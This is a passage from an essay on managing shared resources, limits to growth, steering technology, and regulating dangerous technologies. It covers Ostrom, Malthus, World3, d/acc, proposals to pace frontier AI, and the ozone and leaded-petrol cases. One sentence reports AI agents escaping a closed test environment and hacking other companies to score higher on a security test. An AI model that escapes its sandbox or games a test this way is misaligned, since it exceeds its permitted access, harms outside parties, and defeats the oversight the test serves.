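- The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
- Most of the people affected can help to change the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
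- Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
- Where the resource belongs to a larger system, groups at several levels share the work.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed other scholars' tests of these principles, and about two-thirds of the tests supported them.

Hardin's two remedies can also fail. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) describes grassland that spans Mongolia, Russia and China. Mongolia let herders keep moving between shared seasonal pastures. Russia and China set up state collectives, and China later divided pasture among households. About three-quarters of the Russian grassland was degraded, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and only a tenth of the Mongolian. The countries differ in other ways, so land ownership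 may not explain the whole gap.

Nepal offers a more direct comparison of tools with institutions. Farmers there built irrigation systems from mud, stones and trees, while donors paid for government systems of concrete and steel. At the far end of the canals, where water is hardest to get, farmers grew the equivalent of 2.4 full crops a year on their own systems and 1.8 on the government's. The farmers' systems still did better after researchers adjusted for size, slope, income and other sources of water. One government system, Chiregad, replaced five village systems. Its designers had not learned how the villagers shared the water and the repairs, and it never reliably supplied more than two of the five villages.

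### Whether the lessons hold for the whole earth

Törbel's villagers knew one another and could exclude outsiders. Ostrom and colleagues give several reasons why a global commons such as the atmosphere is harder to manage. It has billions of users, who differ in culture and wealth. Its problems are linked and change so fast that past lessons go out of date. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a government can hold out for special treatment. People also can't move elsewhere if they ruin a global commons, as villagers sometimes could after ruining a pasture.

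Michael McGinnis and Ostrom had been more hopeful in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*. They argued that people face the same basic choice in a village and in world politics, so similar principles should help in both. But facing the same choice doesn't mean that the same principles will work at both scales. Hume's thousand neighbours faced the same choice as his two, and they failed because there were too many of them.

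In *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* (2008), Ostrom herself accepted that effective rules had proved harder to establish globally than locally. She wanted cities, companies, regions and countries to start cutting emissions separately instead of waiting for a single world treaty, so that they could learn from one another and build trust. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (Milinski and Marotzke, 2022) reports laboratory evidence for this approach, although no laboratory can reproduce a negotiation among nearly 200 states.

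Technology can help with monitoring. Villagers could see who had too many cows, and satellites and tracking devices now let much larger groups watch one another. But someone still has to decide how much each user may take, and act when a user takes more.

### Malthus and the date of the limit

Suppose the better grass in Hardin's pasture feeds more families and the number of herders doubles to twenty. Each will then keep 21 cows, worth $20 apiece, and earn $420, hardly more than the $400 each made before. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, thought that improvements usually ended this way.

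Malthus wrote *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) in reply to optimists such as Condorcet, who had recognised that population might one day outgrow the food supply but thought that day was very far off. Malthus answered that it had "long since arrived". He reckoned that unchecked population could double every 25 years, while farmers could at best add the same amount of food in each period. After 225 years, population would have grown 512-fold and food tenfold. He concluded that hunger, disease and vice must constantly hold population down. He attacked Condorcet's insurance funds for the same reason, arguing that almost every man would have a family if he could be sure of providing for it.

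By 2023, when those 225 years ended, world population had grown about eightfold, not 512-fold, and people on average ate better than in 1798. Farmers had learned to raise yields far faster than Malthus thought possible, and as people grew richer they chose to have fewer children. Condorcet had hinted that future couples would limit births, an idea Malthus dismissed as unnatural. Hardin made a similar mistake in 1968, when he concluded that only coercion could restrain population growth. Women then had about five children each on average and now have fewer than 2.5, and outside China, government coercion caused little of the decline.

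Another of Malthus's arguments has held up better. He warned that partial improvement does not imply unlimited progress, even when nobody can say where the limit lies. Breeders had produced sheep with smaller heads and legs, and no one knew how small these could get, but no breeder would ever produce a sheep without a head or legs.

### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model, World3, to look for such limits. Their book *The Limits to Growth*, commissioned by an international group, the Club of Rome, describes how the model links population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In the model, more industry allows more investment, which creates more industry, and a larger population has more children. Industry and population therefore grow exponentially until land,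 resources or pollution holds them back. Because the effects are delayed, people can go far past a limit before they notice.

The book presents twelve scenarios. In the best-known, the "standard run", people carry on as before, resources become scarce, and output and then population collapse in the twenty-first century. If the starting stock of resources is twice as large, pollution causes the collapse instead. Very advanced technology postpones the decline until late in the century. Only a scenario in which people also stabilise population and industrial output avoids overshoot and collapse.

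Many critics have said that the book wrongly predicted that oil and metals would run out before 2000. One of its tables did show known reserves of oil lasting 20 years and copper 21 if use kept growing. But the next column assumed five times the reserves and gave 50 and 48 years, and *The Limits to Growth* said its scenarios were not exact forecasts. Economists had the better objection that its model, World3, contains no prices, so scarcity does not make anyone look for a substitute in the way Simon described, and the metals in his bet with Ehrlich had become cheaper.

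Researchers have since compared the scenarios with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 and 2012 that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found the closest matches in the scenarios with doubled resources and with advanced technology. Because most of the scenarios show similar growth until about now, a good match with the past fifty years does not show which one the world will follow next.

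Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted 35 of the model's settings to fit the data better. Their version still collapses, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later than in the standard run. It reduces the overall error by 18 per cent, but fits food, resources and human welfare worse than the standard run. The newsletter article *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* points out that in this version the world economy should have slumped by 2025, and that vehicle production has not followed the model's curve. World output kept growing in 2025, so the early date now looks wrong, though growth could still meet a limit later.

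### Lighter cans, more metal

Many optimists reply that economies can grow while using fewer natural resources. The first aluminium drinks cans, sold in 1959, weighed 85 grams. By 2011, according to the energy scientist Vaclav Smil, the average was 12.75 grams. But seven times as many cans at the lower weight would take 5 per cent more metal, and people now buy hundreds of billions a year. World production of new aluminium has risen from about 4 million tonnes in 1959 to more than 70 million.

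Relative decoupling means resource use or pollution grows more slowly than the economy, while absolute decoupling means it falls as the economy grows. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and the material needed per dollar of output falls by 2 per cent, total use still rises by about 1 per cent. Total use falls only when efficiency improves faster than output grows.

Efficiency can increase demand, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a new engine halves the fuel a car needs per mile. Driving becomes cheaper, so the owner drives 20 per cent further. She uses 40 per cent less fuel instead of 50 per cent less, so the rebound cancels a fifth of the expected saving. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, which would be a rebound of more than 100 per cent. A review led by Paul Brockway in 2021 concluded that rebounds across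 a whole economy may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings, though such estimates are very uncertain.

The optimists' best evidence is that some countries have cut their carbon dioxide emissions while growing richer. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, found that 35 countries cut their fossil-fuel emissions over the decade to 2024 while their economies grew. Moving factories abroad does not explain all of this, since emissions in many rich countries have fallen even counting those from making imported goods. Yet world emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 1.1 per cent in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel studied 11 rich countries whose emissions fell while their economies grew between 2013 and 2019, and calculated that at those rates they would need more than 220 years on average to cut emissions by 95 per cent.

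Rates can change, however. China's economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2025, but its emissions hardly changed, largely because it was building solar and wind power so quickly. Generating electricity from these sources produces almost no carbon dioxide, so emissions could in principle fall close to zero while an economy grows.

By contrast, the world as a whole has not achieved absolute decoupling from materials. The United Nations estimates that people extracted 30 billion tonnes in 1970 and about 106 billion in 2024. Tonnes are a crude measure of harm, since around half of the total is sand, gravel and similar minerals, and a gram of mercury can do more damage than a tonne of gravel. But there is a limit to how little material a can needs, just as there is a limit to how small Malthus's sheep could be bred.

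Some kinds of growth are mathematically impossible to sustain indefinitely. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rose by 2.3 per cent a year, it would grow about tenfold each century and in less than 400 years would equal all the sunlight the earth absorbs. Optimists can accept this and still hope for better medicine, music and knowledge, which need not use more energy each year. Those who expect energy use to keep growing for thousands of years have to assume that people will leave the planet.

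### Diminishing returns

Progress might also slow because each solution takes more resources than the last. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter makes this argument about institutions in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, specialists and rules. They usually start with measures that need few resources and work well. Later additions need more and achieve less, until a society has little to spare when a new crisis comes. People may then be better off abandoning the system, and it collapses into a simpler one.

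Rome is his main example. Its early conquests paid for themselves with plunder, but once expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for the defence of long borders out of ordinary taxes. Emperors paid for emergencies by reducing the silver in the coins, from almost pure under Augustus to less than 5 per cent by about 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and taxed farmers so heavily that some left their land. Crawford's environmental reports, which grew from ten pages to several hundred, look like a small modern case of the same thing.

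The theory is hard to test because nobody has a good measure of complexity or its returns, so a historian can find diminishing returns before almost any collapse. Plagues and invasions hurt Rome too, and the eastern half of the empire outlived the western by nearly a thousand years. Tainter himself notes that the eastern empire survived in the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. Social innovation can evidently mean removing institutions as well as adding them.

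Research could keep raising the returns, unless research also has diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each one produces. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists estimate that across the American economy, the growth each researcher produces halves every 13 years.

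This worry depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistors on a 1971 chip meant adding 2,300, while doubling them on a chip with 100 billion means adding 100 billion, so today's researchers are vastly more productive if we count transistors added. Which measure is better depends on how people benefit from the improvement. If satisfaction rises with the proportional increase in income, as Stevenson and Wolfers found, percentages are the right measure for living standards, so the worry stands.

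A newer study, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), disputes the cause. Teresa Fort and colleagues followed American firms and their patents over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, and the link between patents and a firm's growth stayed fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patents declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms can file more of them for smaller advances. Still, the finding suggests that slow growth may have more to do with competition, regulation or the spread of new methods, which institutions could address, than with a shortage of discoveries.

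Even if ideas are getting harder to find, societies can keep making progress by adding researchers. They have done so for a century by educating more people, but that source of researchers will shrink as populations stop growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to take over much of the research, in which case the supply of researchers would no longer depend on births.

### Promises and side effects

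Two further criticisms concern how people judge technology. The first is what Agar and colleagues call "horizon bias", the tendency to believe that whatever people can imagine achieving with technology is within close reach. In the early 1970s, they say, cancer researchers expected new drugs to defeat the disease within five years. The second is that people forget failed hopes and remember the successes, so the next promise sounds as convincing as the last. Agar and colleagues compare this with a casino that offers mystery prizes, where a gambler who imagines a Porsche but wins a steak dinner soon goes back for another try.

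The bias matters because technical promises compete with less pleasant remedies. Agar and Whatley complain in a 2024 Project Syndicate article that big companies have based their climate targets on very optimistic forecasts about carbon removal. A company that counts on removing carbon later has less reason to cut its emissions now.

Agar and colleagues overstate their case on cancer when they write that the new drugs have hardly dented overall mortality. Chemotherapy turned childhood leukaemia from a usually fatal disease into one that about nine in ten children survive, and the American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, fell by about a third between 1991 and 2022. But much of that decline came from people giving up smoking, which supports Agar and colleagues' advice to consider social remedies as well as technical ones. Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In early 2020 many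 experts thought a COVID-19 vaccine would take well over a year, but the first people outside trials received one that December. Horizon bias is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but a solution that arrives late can still work if the damage can be dealt with then.

The Consilience Project, a non-profit publisher, argues more broadly that people count a technology's intended benefits as progress and leave out its side effects. In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Cars then spread lead, which damages children's brains, until the last country banned leaded petrol for cars in 2021. By one estimate, lead exposure caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. The Consilience Project adds that regulators usually set a safe limit for one chemical at a time, although nobody can test the combined effect of the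 hundreds that people absorb. It would call a change progress only if its makers had identified and dealt with its side effects "as far as reasonably possible".

Pinker's defenders have a good answer to part of this. Life expectancy more than doubled after 1900, and that figure already reflects deaths from lead, air pollution and other side effects that have had time to appear. It leaves out slower harms, lost intelligence and damage to other species. But delay also does harm, as it did to patients waiting for insulin, and a strict requirement to foresee every effect would have blocked vaccines as well as leaded petrol.

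Ignorance wasn't the main problem with lead either, since doctors had known for centuries that it was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the government left largely to the companies that sold the additive.

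## The case for steering technology and reforming institutions on purpose

Midgley knew that ethanol could stop engines knocking, as lead did, but nobody could patent ethanol. Some writers conclude from cases like this that people should choose deliberately which technologies to develop first, because the most profitable choice may be a bad one. These writers expect a good future only if people make such choices well, which would require better institutions.

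### Getting the order right

In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should try to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it. The principle does not require anyone to suppress a technology for ever. If a weapon and the defence against it will both arrive eventually, people can still try to make sure the defence comes first.

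*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns this into advice for governments and research funders. One technology can reduce the risk from another by making it safer, defending people against it or replacing it. Many governments have subsidised solar power, for example, because it can replace coal.

In *d/acc* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain network, imagines how a city might defend itself against a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air. Within a day of scientists identifying the virus's genetic sequence, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. The advice is to put on a mask if the tester beeps and to stay at home if infected. Only 60 per cent of people follow it, but the outbreak is over in two months.

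A made-up example shows why the order matters. Suppose 100 people have the virus and each would normally infect three others. With no protection, the tenth round of infections would produce about 5.9 million new cases. If filters halve the spread and the testers and masks cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others on average, and the tenth round produces about 35 cases. With testers and masks but no filters, it would produce about 36,000. Ten rounds might take two months, far too little time to fit filters throughout a city.

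### Speed and direction

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argues for developing technology faster and letting markets determine its direction. Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that no central planner could know enough to run an economy. He describes a long campaign against technology under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics", and says that slowing AI down would cost lives.

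Buterin replied a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay would be very harmful. He points out that the world wars look small on a chart of life expectancy beside the century's gains. Fortune (2023) notes that he also blames excessive regulation for holding back biotechnology. But he thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that people who simply maximise profit will not find the right direction. He wants particular caution about AI, which he regards as a new kind of mind that may overtake human minds.

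Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He asks whether a technology helps people protect themselves more than it helps attackers, and whether it does so without giving more power to a central authority.

| | Power stays dispersed | Power becomes centralised |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders** | Air filters, open-source vaccines | Bostrom's surveillance tags |
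| **Helps attackers** | Germ weapons that anyone can make | Robot armies that obey one ruler |

Buterin thinks easy defence and dispersed power support each other. Switzerland is hard to invade, and he believes this helped its people govern themselves. Where attack is easy, people need a protector, who may then stay in power permanently. A central protector can also make mistakes that affect everyone. He blames the World Health Organization, for example, for taking years to acknowledge that COVID-19 spreads through the air. Robot armies would remove a check on dictators, who have always needed soldiers willing to fight.

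The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety, who argued that society might need half a century to build these defences, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. His 2025 update therefore also considers ways to slow AI development. He would start with legal liability for people who use, offer or develop AI systems that do harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. Approval would cover all the chips or none, so that nobody could switch off only a rival's machines.

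A group that can shut down most of the world's AI computing has a lot of centralised power, even if its members have to agree before using it. Buterin's safeguards make abuse harder, but his proposal implies that dispersed defences may not be enough if the danger arrives before they are ready.

### Safety as a public good

Buterin does not explain how to make markets produce more protection. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) calls this a key problem and observes that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply. Suppose an air filter would cost a café owner $1,000 a year, save her $400 in sick leave, and spare her customers and the people they might infect $3,000 worth of illness. The benefits far exceed the cost, but she would lose $600 by buying the filter. She would buy it if the government paid her more than $600 or required every café to have one.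 Nielsen draws a comparison with a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for harm they would otherwise ignore.

In his 2024 essay on wise optimism, Nielsen asks what determines a society's supply of safety. Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals much more power to do harm, yet violence between people has declined. A common explanation is that better norms and institutions increased the supply of safety even faster. This is encouraging, although a long fall in everyday violence is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

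Nielsen proposes "coceleration", or speeding up safety along with technological capabilities. Companies will usually make a product safe enough to sell, so he wants extra effort to go into safety that markets won't supply or may even resist, and into protection outside the product, such as immunity in a population. This gives funders a useful rule for choosing projects, because a laboratory that makes its chatbot more reliable can recover the cost from customers, while the inventor of a cheap disease monitor for sewage may not. The rule doesn't tell them how much safety to fund, and Nielsen admits that safety is awkward to measure as a single quantity.

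### Testing institutions

Nielsen points out that some of the greatest advances, such as voting and civil rights, came from social ideas. Yet people seldom test a new institution as thoroughly as engineers test a new machine. Knowledge about institutions is a public good. A government that tries a new rule takes the risk that it will fail, while other governments can wait and copy it if it works. Officials may also prefer not to learn that their own methods work badly.

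Nielsen and the technologist Kanjun Qiu argue in "A Vision of Metascience" (2022) that scientific institutions should improve through deliberate experiments. For example, a funder could back the proposals that reviewers disagree about most. Suppose five reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, and give another three 10s and two 2s. A funder who goes by the average would pick the first, safer proposal, since the second averages 6.8, while a funder who looks for disagreement would pick the second. Nobody knows which method leads to more discoveries. A large agency could find out by assigning applications to the two methods at random and comparing the results some years later.

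Trials can also expose faults in a design that seems sound in theory. Quadratic funding is a formula for dividing a fund among public goods. It adds up the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total, and the fund pays the difference between that result and the donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project is due $10,000, whereas one person who gives $100 brings it only $100. The formula therefore favours projects that many people value. Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, used it in a series of funding rounds. In the fourth, some of the biggest winners were Twitter personalities whom other people disliked. Buterin noticed that donors could support a project but not oppose one. He proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding in the next round, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that it is very hard to design decentralised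 institutions that deal with harm. This is a problem for d/acc, which relies on such institutions wherever defensive tools are not enough.

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger experiment on how people with different opinions reach agreement, reported in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024). They built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together on fair terms. People in Britain were put in small groups, and each person wrote an opinion on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements.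 Members ranked them and wrote criticisms, which the system used to produce a revised statement.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. A trial with around 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, also brought participants' views closer together. But the human mediators were not professionals, so the comparison does not show that the system outperforms a skilled mediator. The system also didn't check whether the opinions it combined were based on facts, and participants had nothing to lose by agreeing because nobody would act on the result.

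Real communities have since tried related methods on a larger scale. In early 2025 almost 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's next 25 years. They used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote on one another's short statements but not reply to them, which leaves little room for quarrels. An AI system from Google's Jigsaw unit helped summarise the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas won support from at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. Many were easy to like, such as attracting more medical specialists, and voters didn't have to decide what to give up in return, which is usually the harder part of politics. The method can help officials learn what people want, but settling conflicts of interest still requires other institutions.

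### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that technology is hard to steer. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have restricted cars in 1900, but few people foresaw suburbs where almost nobody can manage without a car.

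Steering the order of inventions requires foreseeing their effects and influencing their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. General defences reduce the need for foresight. An air filter, for example, works against germs nobody has identified yet. A rule that restricts a particular technology has to define it, and the definition can soon be out of date. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have applied mainly to AI models costing over $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

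Collingridge advised people to rely less on forecasts and more on choices they could easily correct. His advice resembles Deutsch's argument for open societies, which can find and remove their errors. It favours keeping several technologies in use and trying a new rule for a limited time. It helps much less with a technology whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

Protective research can also create new dangers. Nielsen cites Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse plagues by making the animals infertile and accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. Their result raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox. Even a purely defensive machine can help an aggressor. A reliable missile shield would let a country launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation, as easily tracked enemy submarines would in Bostrom's example, so its enemies might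 attack before the shield was ready. Buterin's test therefore needs to cover who will have a tool and when, as well as what the tool does. An air filter passes easily, but many military technologies would pass in some circumstances and fail in others.

### Who sets the pace of AI

Who should steer AI has become a pressing question. On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, reproduces the text. The signatories warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace this work, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

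A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, the same problem Bob and Sally faced with their radio station. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but any one that slows down alone falls behind.

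Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and his reason for waiting until then fits Collingridge's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. Studying those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, effective steering is possible only for a short time, after models become powerful enough to be informative and before they become too powerful to control.

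At the end of November Amodei outlined a possible law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train or internally use a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
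- The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes stopping altogether because he thinks a halt is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states take the lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will try a 14-day waiting period.

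The forecaster Eli Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it would gain too little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are middle estimates from a model with very uncertain inputs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement.

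David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that Amodei's plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying but small ones cannot. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it. Aghion and Howitt's model explains why a leading company would gain from keeping newcomers out.

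The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law covers. Amodei's plan targets frontier developers, and a law could protect competition by exempting small firms that only adapt existing models. But some safety advocates think small models are dangerous too, especially when anyone can download one and remove its safeguards, and the exemption would leave that risk in place.

Some of Amodei's other positions count against the charge of capture. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for one national law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), the programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, vouches for the sincerity of the other signatories he knows.

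Sincere people can still propose rules that favour their employers. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading when Amodei made his proposal. Karpf agrees that competition is pushing companies towards bad outcomes, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

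An elected legislature would be a more legitimate choice, but companies can lobby it and it may act too slowly. The AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

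## Have institutions caught up with dangerous technologies before?

Governments have usually taken years or decades to control a dangerous technology, so eleven weeks without a law is weak evidence that they will fail. Four older cases are more informative. Governments have almost ended the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and no country still sells leaded petrol for cars. They have only partly controlled nuclear weapons, and they are far from stopping climate change.

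| Danger | When people knew | When rules came |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Treaty in 1987, worldwide ban on the main uses of the worst chemicals from 2010 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | American limits from 1973, last country stopped in 2021 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Partial test ban in 1963, treaty against their spread in 1968, large cuts from 1987 |
| Climate change | 1979 | First treaty in 1992, Paris Agreement in 2015, no sufficient limits yet |

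These dates involve judgement, as Ogburn's did when he measured cultural lag. For example, Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the earth, but the table starts from 1979, when a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause about 3°C of warming.

### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, who put lead in petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs are not flammable or poisonous, so they made refrigerators much safer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators,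 foam and electronics. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since joined. At first they agreed only that rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to help poorer countries pay for the change. Good substitutes existed for spray cans in 1987 but not yet for most refrigerators, and the prospect of limits gave chemical companies a reason to finish developing the missing substitutes.

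Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-destroying substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the Antarctic hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, while NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, ranks this year's as the seventh largest in 48 years. It would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. In a 2009 NASA simulation of a world without controls, two-thirds of all ozone was gone by 2065.

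The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients, or feedstock, for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 per cent typically leaks and find that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They project that these leaks will delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

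Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. Other scientists traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Catching the next offender will depend on measuring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that scientists are losing some of them. In November 2026 governments discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them.

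### Leaded petrol

Almost half a century passed between the first warnings about leaded petrol and serious American limits on it, although lead should have been an easier problem. A country that bans leaded petrol mainly protects its own children, so it does not need to wait for a treaty. Refiners also had alternatives from the start, since they could add ethanol or process the oil differently. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

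The industry's control of research contributed to the delay. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on industry money, argued that people had always absorbed some lead and that their bodies could cope with it. His view dominated until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged it. Patterson had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the earth, work that required an exceptionally clean laboratory. He calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural, which meant that the people Kehoe considered normal were already contaminated.

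A different pollution problem then helped to get lead out of petrol. From 1975 American car makers fitted catalytic converters to reduce smog. Lead ruins the converters, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated in 1985 that the benefits of removing lead far exceeded the costs, and cut the amount permitted in petrol by about 90 per cent. Lead levels in young American children's blood have fallen by more than 90 per cent since the late 1970s.

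Most poorer countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it. Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, and children also absorb lead from soil, old paint and badly recycled batteries. UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that one child in three had a worrying amount of lead in their blood. The ban came too late for many adults. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimate that leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

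### Nuclear weapons

The danger of nuclear weapons was obvious without decades of research. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but wanted to keep its own bombs until inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. The plan failed, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads.

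Governments did agree on narrower rules. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where the tests had spread radioactive fallout. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries kept their weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is one reason. Another is that American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan gave them a partial substitute for bombs of their own.

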